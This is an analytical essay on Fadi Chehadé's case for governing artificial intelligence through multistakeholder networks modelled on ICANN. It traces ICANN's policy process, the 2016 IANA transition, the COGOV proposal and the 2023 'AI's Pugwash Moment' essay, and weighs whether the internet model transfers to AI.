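# Fadi Chehadé's case for governing artificial intelligence on the model of the internet

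## The internet institutions behind the argument, 2012 to 2016

Fadi Chehadé, who ran the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) from 2012 to 2016, argues that networks of governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should govern artificial intelligence, much as such networks already coordinate the internet. He and the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter argued for this approach to digital technology as a whole in a 2019 essay and applied it to AI in July 2023. He revised the argument in a solo essay in April 2024. It draws on his years at ICANN and is hard to judge without knowing what ICANN and related internet bodies do.

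### Names, numbers and protocols

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which work as one because their operators agree on numbers, names and protocols. Each machine on the public network needs a number, its IP address, that no other machine is using. People use names such as ibm.com in place of those numbers, and each name has to lead to the same place from anywhere in the world. The machines also need common protocols, the technical rules for exchanging data.

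Domain names form a hierarchy with the root zone, the master list of top-level domains, at the top. Some top-level domains are generic, such as .com and .info, and others belong to countries, such as .br for Brazil. A company called a registry keeps the list of all names under one top-level domain, and companies called registrars sell those names to the public. If there were two rival roots, the same address could lead to two different places. Chehadé described this danger to the journalist Barton Gellman in Worth's *A Conversation With Fadi Chehadé*, and added that some countries had threatened to set up their own roots.

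ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in 1998, manages the root of the domain name system and makes policy for generic domains. Its remit is narrow. ICANN (2012) told the press that it does not control content, cannot stop spam and does not deal with access to the internet. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, ICANN may make policy on names only where a uniform rule is reasonably necessary to keep the naming system open, interoperable, resilient, secure or stable.

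ICANN also coordinates IP addresses at the top level, and five regional registries (for Africa, North America, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Europe with its neighbours) allocate them to network operators. The registries have no control over what people send through those addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the basic protocols, and its participants take part as individuals rather than as representatives of an employer or government. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web with its member organisations, staff and the public. Neither body can force anyone to adopt its standards, but manufacturers adopt them so that their devices can communicate with others.

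The United Nations created the Internet Governance Forum after the World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in 2005, so that governments, companies and civil society could discuss policy on equal terms. Unlike the other institutions, the forum makes no decisions.

People in this field call the arrangement multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in making the rules. The rival is multilateral governance, in which only states make the rules, through treaties and intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of these disputes, thinks the term "multistakeholder" is misleading. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he pointed out that nobody used the word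 when the IETF, the address registries and ICANN were taking shape. The common term was "privatization". The internet community took up "multistakeholder" at the World Summit between 2002 and 2005, partly because it made it easier for governments to accept that at ICANN they were only advisers to a private corporation.

Mueller's complaint matters for anyone who wants to copy the model. On his account, the internet bodies were different because states had left real decisions to non-state actors, whereas any organisation can claim to invite many kinds of people to a meeting. He also concedes that open participation is less equal than it looks. It takes time and money, he told Hendrix (2025) in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, so specialists and businesses with a stake in the outcome do most of it.

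### How an ICANN policy becomes binding

The work of the IETF and the W3C can fairly be called voluntary. ICANN's work is only partly so, as a minor rule about expired domain names shows.

ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which speaks for individual users, asked what should happen when the holder of a domain name forgets to renew it, and ICANN published a report on the issue on 5 December 2008. The issue then went to the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN in which registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users work out policy for generic domains. According to the GNSO, its council set up a working group in June 2009 with representatives of those constituencies, and other interested parties and invited experts could also take part. The group published a first report in May 2010, took public comments and finished in June 2011. The council adopted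 the recommendations unanimously that July, and ICANN's board did the same in October. Another team helped the staff draft the policy's wording, which went out for a further round of comment in October 2012. ICANN (2013) gave every accredited registrar and generic registry until 31 August 2013 to comply.

The whole process took four years and nearly nine months, and no government voted. It produced ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, whose current version (2024) requires a registrar to warn the holder about a month before expiry, again about a week before, and once more within five days afterwards if nobody has renewed or deleted the name. Before deleting an expired name, the registrar must stop it from working for a time so that the holder notices. Most generic registries must then give the former holder 30 days to recover a deleted name. The policy also includes non-binding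 advice for registrars, such as asking customers for a second e-mail address that does not depend on the domain.

ICANN enforces its policies through contracts. Under its *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023), a registrar promises to follow the policies already in force and those ICANN adopts later, provided the new policies follow the agreed procedure and stay within a listed set of topics. A registrar that does not fix a breach within 21 days of notice can lose its accreditation, though it may contest the decision in arbitration or in court. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) holds registries to the same duty and lets ICANN audit them up to twice a year. It also requires that, with few exceptions, all names in a generic domain be registered through accredited registrars, so a registrar without accreditation is largely excluded from that business. Registrars must also make their customers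 accept that ICANN policy can lead to the suspension or cancellation of a name.

ICANN uses these powers. In 2025, by its own count, it issued registrars ten breach notices and eight terminations, mostly over unpaid fees, and issued registries none. *Freenom gets yet another ICANN breach notice* (Murphy, 2023) reports that ICANN was also demanding proof that Freenom's registrar complied with the rule on expired names, after customers had apparently been unable to recover names they had let lapse. In August 2026 ICANN terminated two more registrars, one of them for responding too slowly to phishing, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*.

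At the top of the system, though, ICANN relies on trust rather than a contract. When South Sudan became a country, ICANN had to add .ss to the root. Chehadé told Gellman that he had "no legal authority" over the operators of the root servers, the machines that publish the root, but that they always comply.

The model combines voluntary standards, customary cooperation at the root and private contracts that can force a company out of a line of business. The contracts work because anyone who wants to run a generic domain needs a place in the one root that everybody uses. Mueller doubts that the model can be carried over to AI, partly because AI has no central root zone. He asks of those who want to govern AI globally, "What is their point of leverage for governance?"

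### Chehadé at ICANN

Chehadé came to ICANN from business. He was born in Beirut to Egyptian parents, left Lebanon in 1980 during the civil war, and took degrees in New York and at Stanford. In 1998 he founded RosettaNet, a coalition of technology companies that agreed on common standards for doing business with one another online. He later ran IBM's technology services in the Middle East and North Africa. RosettaNet is the part of his career relevant to his later argument, because there he persuaded competitors to accept shared rules that no law required, long before he dealt with governments.

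Chehadé's account of how he got the job at ICANN does not fit the dates. In GROCO's *Ethos, AI, and Internet Governance with Fadi Chehadé*, the transcript of an interview for the programme *American Dreams*, he describes a call from Washington "because of the Edward Snowden revelations" and says he could not refuse while his country was under pressure over them. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed the agency's mass surveillance in June 2013. ICANN's board had authorised Chehadé's employment agreement more than a year earlier, on 31 May 2012 (ICANN, *Board Activities and Meetings*, 2012), and he took office on 14 September 2012 (ICANN, 2012). The revelations shaped the job, but they cannot have been his reason for taking it.

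Two of Chehadé's other recollections need qualifying. He says that he found only "a couple of dozen" top-level domains and led the effort that brought the number to 1,500. The lower figure can only refer to generic domains, since countries already had their own. He also inherited the programme he carried out. Jesdanun (2012) reported in *Internet group picks little-known executive as CEO* that ICANN was already "pushing through a major change" in internet addresses when it chose him. Chehadé also says that the staff grew from fewer than 100 people to nearly 500, in 35 countries. His biography for Congress in July 2015, *Fadi Chehadé* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2015), gave the number of countries as 25. ICANN may have opened in ten more before he left in 2016, but the lower figure dates from his time there. Neither point contradicts his main claim that ICANN became more international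 under him.

The pressure he describes was real, and some of it predated Snowden's disclosures. The US Department of Commerce oversaw ICANN through the contract for the IANA functions, which include maintaining the root zone, even though Washington praised ICANN for its independence from governments. Other governments attacked this contradiction at an ITU conference in late 2012. Mueller believes that the dispute had already helped persuade the Obama administration to give up its oversight, and that Snowden added to the pressure. The link to surveillance was political, since American control of ICANN played no part in the NSA's programmes, but foreign leaders could hardly be expected to separate the two.

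On 7 October 2013 Chehadé, for ICANN, and the heads of nine other technical bodies, including the IETF, the W3C and all five address registries, signed the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013). They warned against national fragmentation of the internet and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments and other participants on an equal footing. Two days later Chehadé met President Dilma Rousseff in Brasília. Her phone had been a target of the surveillance, and by his account to Gellman she told him, "I now need to pay attention." He also remembers Angela Merkel proposing first a German and then a European internet. He says he saw preparations in China to split the root, but his word is the only evidence for them.

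Chehadé's contact with Rousseff led to NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2014 that the two of them convened outside the UN with the operator of the .br domain. Speakers from government, business and civil society queued in separate lines that took turns, so a minister waited like anyone else. The participants protested against mass surveillance, discussed how to make ICANN independent and accountable, and tried to agree on principles for internet governance. Mueller calls the meeting "Peak Multi-stakeholderism", though he dislikes the term.

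The largest concession had already come on 14 March 2014, when the Commerce Department announced that it intended to give up its role. Chehadé told Ku (2014) that the United States was keeping an old promise to "step back and be equal to everybody at the table". Washington had made that promise in 1998, with a deadline of September 2000. It missed that deadline and later missed the new one, September 2015.

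The handover was delayed partly because the US government required ICANN first to rewrite its bylaws and accept new means of holding it to account. ICANN had never satisfied its critics that it answered to anyone. It had once let internet users elect some of its board members, but it isolated the critics they chose and then abolished the elections. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz and his allies argued that President Obama was giving the internet away to Russia and China. The transfer went through in October 2016, with Democratic and some Republican support, after Chehadé had left. It ended American oversight of the naming functions but not American jurisdiction. ICANN is still a California corporation, and arbitration with its registrars takes place in Los Angeles County.

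Chehadé presents these years as proof that governments, companies and engineers can keep a global resource unified when states are inclined to divide it. The handover is good evidence that a government will sometimes give up such a power. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in other fields, because the subject was so narrow. The handover took 18 years even though domain names were new, almost no government had legal authority over them, and everyone would have lost if the root had split.

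### The NETmundial Initiative

Chehadé tried to extend the model to non-technical questions while he was still in office. In November 2014 ICANN, the World Economic Forum and CGI, Brazil's multistakeholder internet committee, launched the NETmundial Initiative. A few days later he told Gellman that ICANN dealt only with the technical side, and that nobody had taken charge of questions such as privacy and the protection of children online. If internet users did not fill the gap, he said, "someone else will step into that vacuum". He wanted people to bring ideas and projects, and called the initiative an effort to "crowd source governance of the Internet".

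The first setback came within weeks, when the Internet Society, whose previous president had signed the Montevideo Statement with Chehadé, declined to join the Initiative's council. The Society objected that the founders had not built the Initiative from the bottom up. The Initiative lapsed in 2016. The Society's refusal had hurt its standing, but the Initiative probably had a deeper problem, which Mueller sees in any attempt to found an institution where others already hold power or want it. Governments considered privacy and child protection their own responsibility and were already legislating on both. The Initiative did not control a root zone and had no contracts, so a government or company that disliked its conclusions could stay away.

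## The proposal for digital co-governance, 2018 to 2020

Chehadé's next chance to extend the internet's methods came in July 2018, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him to a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel, chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma, was to consider how governments, companies and others could manage the effects of digital technology together. In March 2019, three months before the panel reported, Slaughter and Chehadé published their own proposal, which they called digital co-governance, in a short essay, *How to Govern a Digitally Networked World*. Most of the practical detail is in *Digital Norms*, a paper Chehadé had written that January with Nora Abusitta, a former ICANN colleague.

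### The argument of the 2019 essay

Slaughter and Chehadé first argue that governments built today's international institutions for the problems of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and that these institutions cannot work at "Internet speed". Treaties are slow, but ICANN, an example of the alternative, took almost five years to make a minor rule on expired domain names. Chehadé and Abusitta want their networks to finish in less than twelve months.

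The essay next claims that no government or group of governments can do the job. *Digital Norms* attributes this to private companies running most of the internet's infrastructure and services across many jurisdictions. That is a real difficulty, but the claim of impossibility was already doubtful in 2019. The European Union's data protection law had been in force since May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Later in 2019, Richard Samans, then a managing director of the World Economic Forum, observed that new laws in China and Brazil looked very similar to it. His chapter appears in *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation*, edited by Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues (2019). Slaughter and Chehadé also mention that Apple's chief executive wanted an American version. A group of governments had therefore written rules that others were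 copying, though the world still had more than 120 different privacy laws.

The essay bases the design of its proposal on the claim that, because the internet is a network of networks, its governing structures "should be, too". This does not follow, because the way engineers connect machines does not settle who should decide what people may do with them. Banks in different countries also form a network for payments, and states still license and inspect them. The argument needs the further premise that only dispersed bodies can govern a dispersed system well, which the essay does not defend.

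The description of the internet is also incomplete. *The Forgotten Preconditions for a Well-Functioning Internet* (2021) describes how a decentralised design still produced control points over access, naming, trust and reputation, where name registries and web infrastructure companies act as gatekeepers. ICANN's own power depends on one of these points, the root. If a technology's structure did determine how it should be governed, these gatekeepers would be a reason for a central authority.

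*Digital Norms* makes a better argument, based on the internet institutions' record. Chehadé and Abusitta divide the digital world into an infrastructure layer of connected networks, a logical layer of names and numbers, and an economic and societal layer that contains everything people do online. They argue that because experts from government, business and civil society wrote working rules for the lower two layers, the same method should work for the top one. The record is good, but compliance is a different problem in the top layer. Network operators have to follow the numbering rules to stay connected, while a company may earn more by ignoring a rule on personal data than its rivals do by obeying it.

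Slaughter and Chehadé's precedents have the same weakness. They cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Stability Board and ICANN as successful "networks of national regulators". ICANN is not a network of regulators, since governments only advise it. The Basel Committee is one, and its standards take effect because its members have legal powers over banks in their own countries.

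### From an issue to a norm

Under the proposal, a central hub brings together a network of people from government, business and civil society to deal with one issue. They design a digital norm, which is a practical rule with guidance for applying it. Anyone may adopt the norm, and governments turn it into law only as "a last resort". The essay names facial-recognition data as a suitable issue but does not work through the example. The procedure in *Digital Norms* can be applied to an imaginary case in which shops scan customers' faces to spot known thieves.

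The organisers would start by classifying the issue and choosing the most local level at which a rule makes sense. A national norm might be enough for a domestic chain, but shops that share images across borders would need a regional one. In the essay the hub starts this process, whereas in *Digital Norms* the interested parties form the network themselves and the hub only helps to coordinate. This affects membership, because whoever starts a network has a say in who joins it.

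A core group of about a dozen experts would then write the norm. In this case they might include a retailer, a maker of recognition software, a data protection official and a civil liberties lawyer. They would elect a chair and volunteer part of their time, while a wider group followed the work and commented at set times. The norm might require shops to post a sign at the door and to delete, within a day, every face image that matches no suspect. It might also ban them from selling the images. Chehadé and Abusitta want each norm to include a means of verification and a way to settle disputes, so the experts would also have to decide who may check the deletion records and where a wrongly identified customer can complain.

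Each shop then decides whether to adopt the norm. One chain adopts it because its customers are uneasy, while a competitor keeps the images. The hub lists the norm in an exchange so that shops elsewhere don't have to start from scratch. The competitor's customers don't benefit from the norm until it becomes law, but a parliament can use it as a blueprint for legislation if too many chains refuse it.

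Chehadé and Abusitta could cite one trial. In late 2017 the World Economic Forum began hosting such networks, and by April 2018 a pilot group had produced a safety norm for industrial devices connected to the internet. Samans reported in 2019 that various industries were piloting it. The trial is fair evidence that a mixed group can write a norm in about half a year. Neither *Digital Norms* nor Samans gives a figure for adoption, so there is not yet evidence of that.

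### COGOV and its rivals

The members of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation agreed that digital cooperation needed improvement, but not on how to improve it. Their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), offers three models as starting points for discussion. One of them, the "distributed co-governance architecture" or COGOV, closely resembles Chehadé's plan.

COGOV has three parts:

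- Digital cooperation networks are temporary groups that form around a single issue and may design norms for it. Governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers can all join.
- Network support platforms are permanent institutions that host these groups. They provide facilities and help to find participants, but leave the content alone.
- A network of networks loosely coordinates the rest. It holds an annual forum and runs a research cooperative and an exchange for norms, and its decisions bind nobody.

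Chehadé's proposal separates the design of norms from their enforcement. COGOV's networks publish voluntary norms and have no authority over anyone, while governments remain free to turn a norm into law and to rule on disputes. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital norms*, an introduction to the proposal, treats this separation as central. The separation is meant to let experts work as fast as the technology changes while governments keep their power to enforce.

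Chehadé and Abusitta deserve credit for most of COGOV's structure and some of its wording. *Digital Norms*, which appeared five months before the panel's report, has the same three parts, which it calls norm design networks, network platforms and a network of networks. It already contains the research cooperative, the exchange and the split between design and enforcement. It also says that platforms should not interfere in a network's "work product or composition", a phrase that recurs in the description of COGOV.

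Their paper drew on earlier work, citing Slaughter's books on networks and a panel under Toomas Ilves, then president of Estonia, which had proposed its own architecture. The UN panel added the annual forum to the paper's design and put more emphasis on including developing countries and marginalised groups, but did not choose COGOV over the other models. DotAsia, the organisation behind the .asia domain, remarked that COGOV mimics the way ICANN already works.

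The first rival, "Internet Governance Forum Plus", would keep the existing UN forum, which already had 114 national, regional and youth offshoots, and give it the means to produce results. A "policy incubator" would draft proposals for bodies that can make decisions, and a help desk would direct governments to expert advice. The other rival, the "Digital Commons Architecture", was inspired by the treaties on space and the sea. A UN agency, an industry group or another organisation would lead each strand of work, and an annual meeting with a small UN secretariat would issue guidance. Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, thought this the most practical of the three. None of them would have had the power to compel anyone, so the choice was mainly about who would organise the work.

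### Enforcement and the cost of taking part

Chehadé and Abusitta wrote that moral and economic incentives "may prove sufficient" to enforce voluntary norms, and that governments can step in where they do not. The Internet Governance Project, the research group that Mueller co-founded, found the idea of collecting norms interesting but asked why anyone would join COGOV's networks or apply what they produced. It thought that a network recommended by the UN, without roots in the internet community, "might be dead upon arrival", and that a research group could do the same work. It added that states "won't be asking for permission to regulate the Internet".

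The complaint about the UN's role is the weaker one, since COGOV allows anyone to form a network without asking the UN. The question about incentives is much harder to answer, because a shop that wants to keep pictures of its customers is not bound by anything like ICANN's contracts. Turning to governments solves the problem of enforcement but weakens the argument from speed, because slow institutions are still needed to bind those who do not accept a norm voluntarily. A parliament might still save time by starting from a draft that companies had tried out, but this is a smaller benefit than the one promised in the essay.

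Taking part also requires money and staff. The panel acknowledged that technical bodies often leave out small and developing countries, and that people from those countries may be unable to contribute much even when invited. It counted more than a thousand existing mechanisms for digital cooperation. COGOV would add a stream of short-lived groups, and a ministry with two digital specialists could follow only a few of them. Daniel Nanghaka, who wrote on Africa in the volume by Kleinwächter and colleagues, put the share of Africans online at under 20%. Unpaid experts are also likely to come from employers who can spare them, which favours large companies and well-funded universities.

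When panel members presented the draft models in Geneva in April 2019, the audience asked who would pay and how the networks would prevent "land-grabs" by political and business interests. According to Digital Watch's *Road-testing governance models with the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), the panel promised proposals for a trust fund and said that all participants would have to choose together what to promote. A fund can pay for travel and perhaps salaries, but choosing together offers little protection against a company that sends ten people to a meeting where a poor country has one.

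Even Samans, who wrote as if the panel had settled on COGOV, wondered "how and where will the dots be connected" among so many separate norms. Chehadé's plan gives that job to the hub. But he and Abusitta were so wary of a powerful hub that they suggested moving it to a different platform every year, dividing its tasks or placing it under the networks' supervision. Such a hub could point out that two networks had published contradictory norms, but it could not make either network change its norm. Samans thought the Internet Governance Forum might connect the norms if the UN widened the forum's remit.

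### What the UN did with the models

The UN's follow-up favoured IGF Plus. When Guterres received the report in June 2019, he called for a broad consultation. The Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) focused its part of that consultation mainly on the forum's future. The forum also gave IGF Plus special attention in a main session in Berlin that November. Germany, the host, had already promised to support the model. eTrade for all's *Digital governance* gives a practical reason for preferring it: governments did not want new multilateral mandates, and the forum already had one.

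Guterres later drew on the panel's work for a roadmap. The United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists "a more effective architecture for digital cooperation" among the roadmap's aims. The UN never set up COGOV, but COGOV's networks and platforms did not need UN approval, and the World Economic Forum was already developing policy in nine areas of technology with nearly 30 governments. The system still lacked the hub, which Chehadé and Abusitta considered necessary to hold it together.

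### "Geeks, not governments"

In July 2020, Chehadé returned to the technical layers in *Keep the geeks in charge of the internet*. He argued that "geeks, not governments" should look after IP addresses and domain names, and warned that in the wrong hands these identifiers could be used to split the internet or control its users. He recalled that a group of governments had tried to take them over in December 2012, and saw another attempt in a proposal at the ITU for a new core network standard. He also accused activists and democratic governments of careless intrusion, which could make the technical bodies "easy prey for authoritarian regimes".

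The essay deals only with names, numbers and protocols, and Chehadé still counts governments among the participants in ICANN's decisions, so the slogan is less of a retreat from co-governance than it sounds. His example of democratic interference is President Trump's threat to regulate social media after Twitter attached a fact-check warning to two of his tweets, but such regulation would not have affected domain names. Chehadé also leaves out that the US government oversaw the naming functions until 2016. The identifiers were stable under that oversight for most of their history, so their stability does not show that engineers must be free of governments.

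Two months earlier, a sale involving Chehadé had tested ICANN's accountability. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the non-profit registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for about $1.1 billion. Domain Name Wire reported that Chehadé advised Ethos on the deal and later became its co-chief executive. Abusitta was its chief purpose officer. Nearly 900 organisations urged the Society not to sell, according to SiliconANGLE. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) record that the board withheld its consent on 30 April, partly because the registry would have had to carry $360 million of debt. ICANN protected the public interest as it saw it, but it needed a contract clause to do so, and the attorney general's letter was among its reasons.

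## Applying the internet model to AI after ChatGPT, 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI an urgent matter for governments, and by the following summer several groups had proposed international bodies to deal with it. Slaughter and Chehadé applied digital co-governance to AI in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published on 24 July 2023. The title refers to the meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons that began in 1957, and the essay calls for a similar movement on AI. The OECD, UNESCO, the European Union and the US government had already published principles, so the movement would mainly connect people, agree on measures and make sure they were carried out.

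In 2019 the two authors claimed that no group of governments could govern digital technology. In 2023 they take a more careful position, assigning some of the work of governing AI to networks and conceding that another part needs an institution with power to act.

### Four functions and their structures

Slaughter and Chehadé believe a network must be designed for a specific function, and they name four. The list comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ho and colleagues call the four items "objectives" and use "function" for eight activities, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance, which they match to the objectives. Their version is more useful for judging the essay because the activities indicate how much power each objective requires. The right-hand column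 below omits activities they marked only "maybe".

| Function in the essay | Structure proposed by Slaughter and Chehadé | Activities it requires, according to Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading beneficial technology | A combined innovation and collaboration network | Building consensus on opportunities and risks; widening access |
| Harmonising regulation | A distributed network with many hubs | Setting standards; helping countries apply them |
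| Ensuring safe development and use | An information hub, with a hierarchical institution to act | Building consensus; setting standards; helping countries apply them |
| Managing geopolitical risks | None | Monitoring compliance; controlling inputs such as chips |

Most of the network types come from *The Chessboard and the Web* (Slaughter, 2017), a book on foreign policy. A cumulation network divides a large job among many contributors and collects the results in one place, as Wikipedia does. In an innovation network, an organisation invites outsiders to solve its problems, as Procter & Gamble does through an online platform. A collaboration network links small teams that have to adapt together, and Slaughter's main example is the American special operations forces in Iraq. The network for harmonising regulation is the digital co-governance of 2019.

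The book also gives a reason to doubt the plan for spreading AI's benefits. Slaughter advised using innovation networks for specific problems, such as "how to curb illegal fishing" rather than "how to save the oceans", and only where the organisation at the centre has enough time and money. Bringing useful AI to the whole world is closer to the second, broader kind of problem. The essay narrows the task a little by suggesting hubs for particular regions or UN development goals, but it does not say who would pay for them.

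Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is probably a better precedent. Slaughter's book praises it for immunising more than 500 million children, and Ho and colleagues cite it as a model for a partnership to widen access to AI. It has a central secretariat, money from the Gates Foundation and drug companies to supply the vaccines. An AI equivalent would have to pay for computing power, internet connections and training, and decide which models to withhold, since the same general-purpose system can help a chemist find a drug or a poison.

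Co-governance is best suited to harmonising regulation. Ho and colleagues think this requires common standards and help in applying them, but not inspections or control over chips. Companies also have some reason to cooperate, because incompatible national rules make their systems harder to export. Slaughter and Chehadé argue that AI is too broad and changes too quickly for one regulator, or even several, to guide it alone. They also want the network to experiment with different kinds of regulation. That is sensible at an early stage, but experiments produce different rules, and co-governance gives no hub the authority to choose between them.

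The European Union has found one way to combine broad participation with authority. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe how a large group of stakeholders was drafting the codes for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, while the European Commission would oversee compliance with the law. This is close to Chehadé's separation of design from enforcement, except that the law came before the voluntary drafting.

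Slaughter and Chehadé list the management of geopolitical risks but say nothing more about it. According to Ho and colleagues, the risk is that countries gain so much from leading in AI that they hesitate to regulate their own developers. The only existing effort their paper lists under controlling inputs is export controls on semiconductors, which some states impose on others. A self-governing network of volunteers can do little to manage these risks. The omission affects the other functions too, because a government that fears falling behind will not want its companies to accept a norm that slows them down.

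### The information hub and its limits

The essay's model for safety is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988 to give governments scientific information. The Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative, a project of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, had just proposed a Global AI Observatory on the same pattern. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* that it run a database of incidents and a registry of the most influential systems, pool data on spending and use, study AI's effects on fields such as work and health, offer governments model laws, and publish an annual report. It would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments, as the IPCC does, but it would have to work much faster.

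Slaughter and Chehadé acknowledge that a hub that gathers information cannot act on it quickly, so AI still needs a hierarchical body of states that can take decisions and carry them out. Their example is "a functioning UN Security Council". Slaughter had already argued in her 2017 book that networks in general need some hierarchy to direct resources, control quality and decide quickly. Even Wikipedia, she wrote, depends on a foundation with paid staff who settle disputes.

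An imaginary case shows how important this concession is. A company publishes a model that anyone can download, and researchers in another country discover that it gives usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. They report this to the observatory. Its staff record what the model is for and how the company trained and tested it, ask other laboratories to repeat the experiment, and warn governments within days. A co-governance network then drafts a norm that developers should test for such abilities before release. Several companies adopt the norm and withdraw similar models.

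The original company refuses, because its customers would go to a competitor. The observatory can publish the refusal, and the network can leave the company off its list of adopters, but neither can order it to stop. The company's own government can, if it has a suitable law and is willing to use it. If that government regards the model as a national asset, other countries can use only persuasion and sanctions unless an institution above them has the power to decide. By then thousands of people may have downloaded copies that no institution can recall. The powers would therefore have to apply before release, which is a much larger demand than the power to stop a model in an emergency.

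The essay identifies this institution as what the network lacks, but does not say who would belong to it, how they would vote or when they could intervene. The comparison with the Security Council is not encouraging, since the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have a veto there. The word "functioning" suggests that the authors know this.

Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), the Initiative's own plan, goes slightly further. It proposes five parts, including the observatory and a separate body with "limited enforcement powers" that the UN might help to create. This body could issue a "technology passport" to make it easier to assess systems across borders. If enough countries refused to admit a system without a passport, the body would have some of the leverage over developers that ICANN has over registrars through accreditation.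 However, this leverage would come from the countries' laws, and people can download some models from abroad without anyone's permission.

### Ukraine's request to remove .ru

Slaughter and Chehadé cite ICANN's response to the war in Ukraine as evidence that internet institutions can handle political questions as well as technical ones. Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain, .ru, from the root zone, and ICANN refused.

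Fedorov (2022), then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, sent the request on 28 February, four days after the full-scale invasion. He wanted ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic counterpart and .su, the old Soviet domain. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of websites in those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that this would hinder Russian propaganda. In a separate request, he would ask the regional registry for Europe to withdraw its Russian members' IP addresses.

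ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. He told Fedorov that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain unilaterally, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised people inside the country concerned. Olive (2022) repeated to ICANN's community leaders that daily management of such domains is a local responsibility, in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*. The European address registry also turned Ukraine down.

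The essay incorrectly says that 12 institutions in four countries manage the root zone. Those institutions operate the servers that publish it. David Conrad explained on a mailing list for network operators that the company Verisign maintains the zone itself and that IANA, which ICANN runs, sends Verisign requests for changes. John (2024) quoted this explanation in his reply and agreed with it. Control over the contents of the root zone is therefore less dispersed than the essay suggests.

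ICANN's refusal was valuable because it showed the organization keeping to its rules in the first week of a war, when much of the world sympathized with Ukraine. If ICANN had cut off Russia, it could not have expected other governments to trust it with their own domains. It was not protecting Russian domains as such, and Domain Incite saw nothing in Marby's letter to prevent ICANN from retiring .su later under a properly approved policy.

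But ICANN declined to decide whether Russia deserved sanctions or whether cutting off propaganda was worth the harm to ordinary users. Marby said such decisions lay outside its mission. ICANN was right not to act, because almost everyone wants the naming system to keep working while governments quarrel. A dangerous AI model, however, remains a danger for as long as it keeps running, so a body that refused every request to shut one down, as ICANN refused Fedorov's request, would be useless. ICANN's 2020 decision to block the sale of the .org registry would have been better evidence that it can govern, because it used its power against a company that wanted the sale to go ahead.

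### Does the internet model transfer?

Slaughter and Chehadé attribute the success of ICANN and its sister organisations to their self-governing structure. But the organisations may equally have succeeded because their task was unusually well suited to cooperation. If so, a faithful copy of the structure could still fail for AI. Several writers and speakers examined this question in 2025 and 2026. Few had the 2023 essay in mind, but they tested assumptions it depends on.

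One assumption of the internet model is that participants gain by sharing standards, as network operators do. But an AI developer can sell a model that shares no standards with its rivals' models, and may earn more by keeping its methods and test results secret. At an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves" (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). Nobody at the session had a full answer. Luca Belli, one of the session's chairs, added that a few large companies control AI systems, whereas the internet grew out of an open, decentralised design.

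Vint Cerf, who helped create the internet's basic protocols and works for a company with large investments in AI, was more hopeful, though he too has called the internet and AI "different beasts". He pointed to new protocols that let AI agents from different makers work together. Developers have a reason to share these protocols, because an agent that cannot communicate with others is less useful. This work is a counterpart to that of the IETF, and is probably where the internet model fits AI best. The fit does not extend to safety, because two agents can exchange messages flawlessly while one helps its user commit fraud. Cerf himself wanted providers to bear liability and to meet higher standards in risky uses such as medical diagnosis, which would require legislators and courts.

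The internet model also assumes that the governing body has a narrow remit. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Sophia Bekele compares ICANN to the keeper of an address book who does not tell people what to write in their letters. Most disputes about AI, however, are about what a system says, what it helps people do and whom it harms. ICANN could leave such questions to others, but they would make up most of the work of a body that governs AI.

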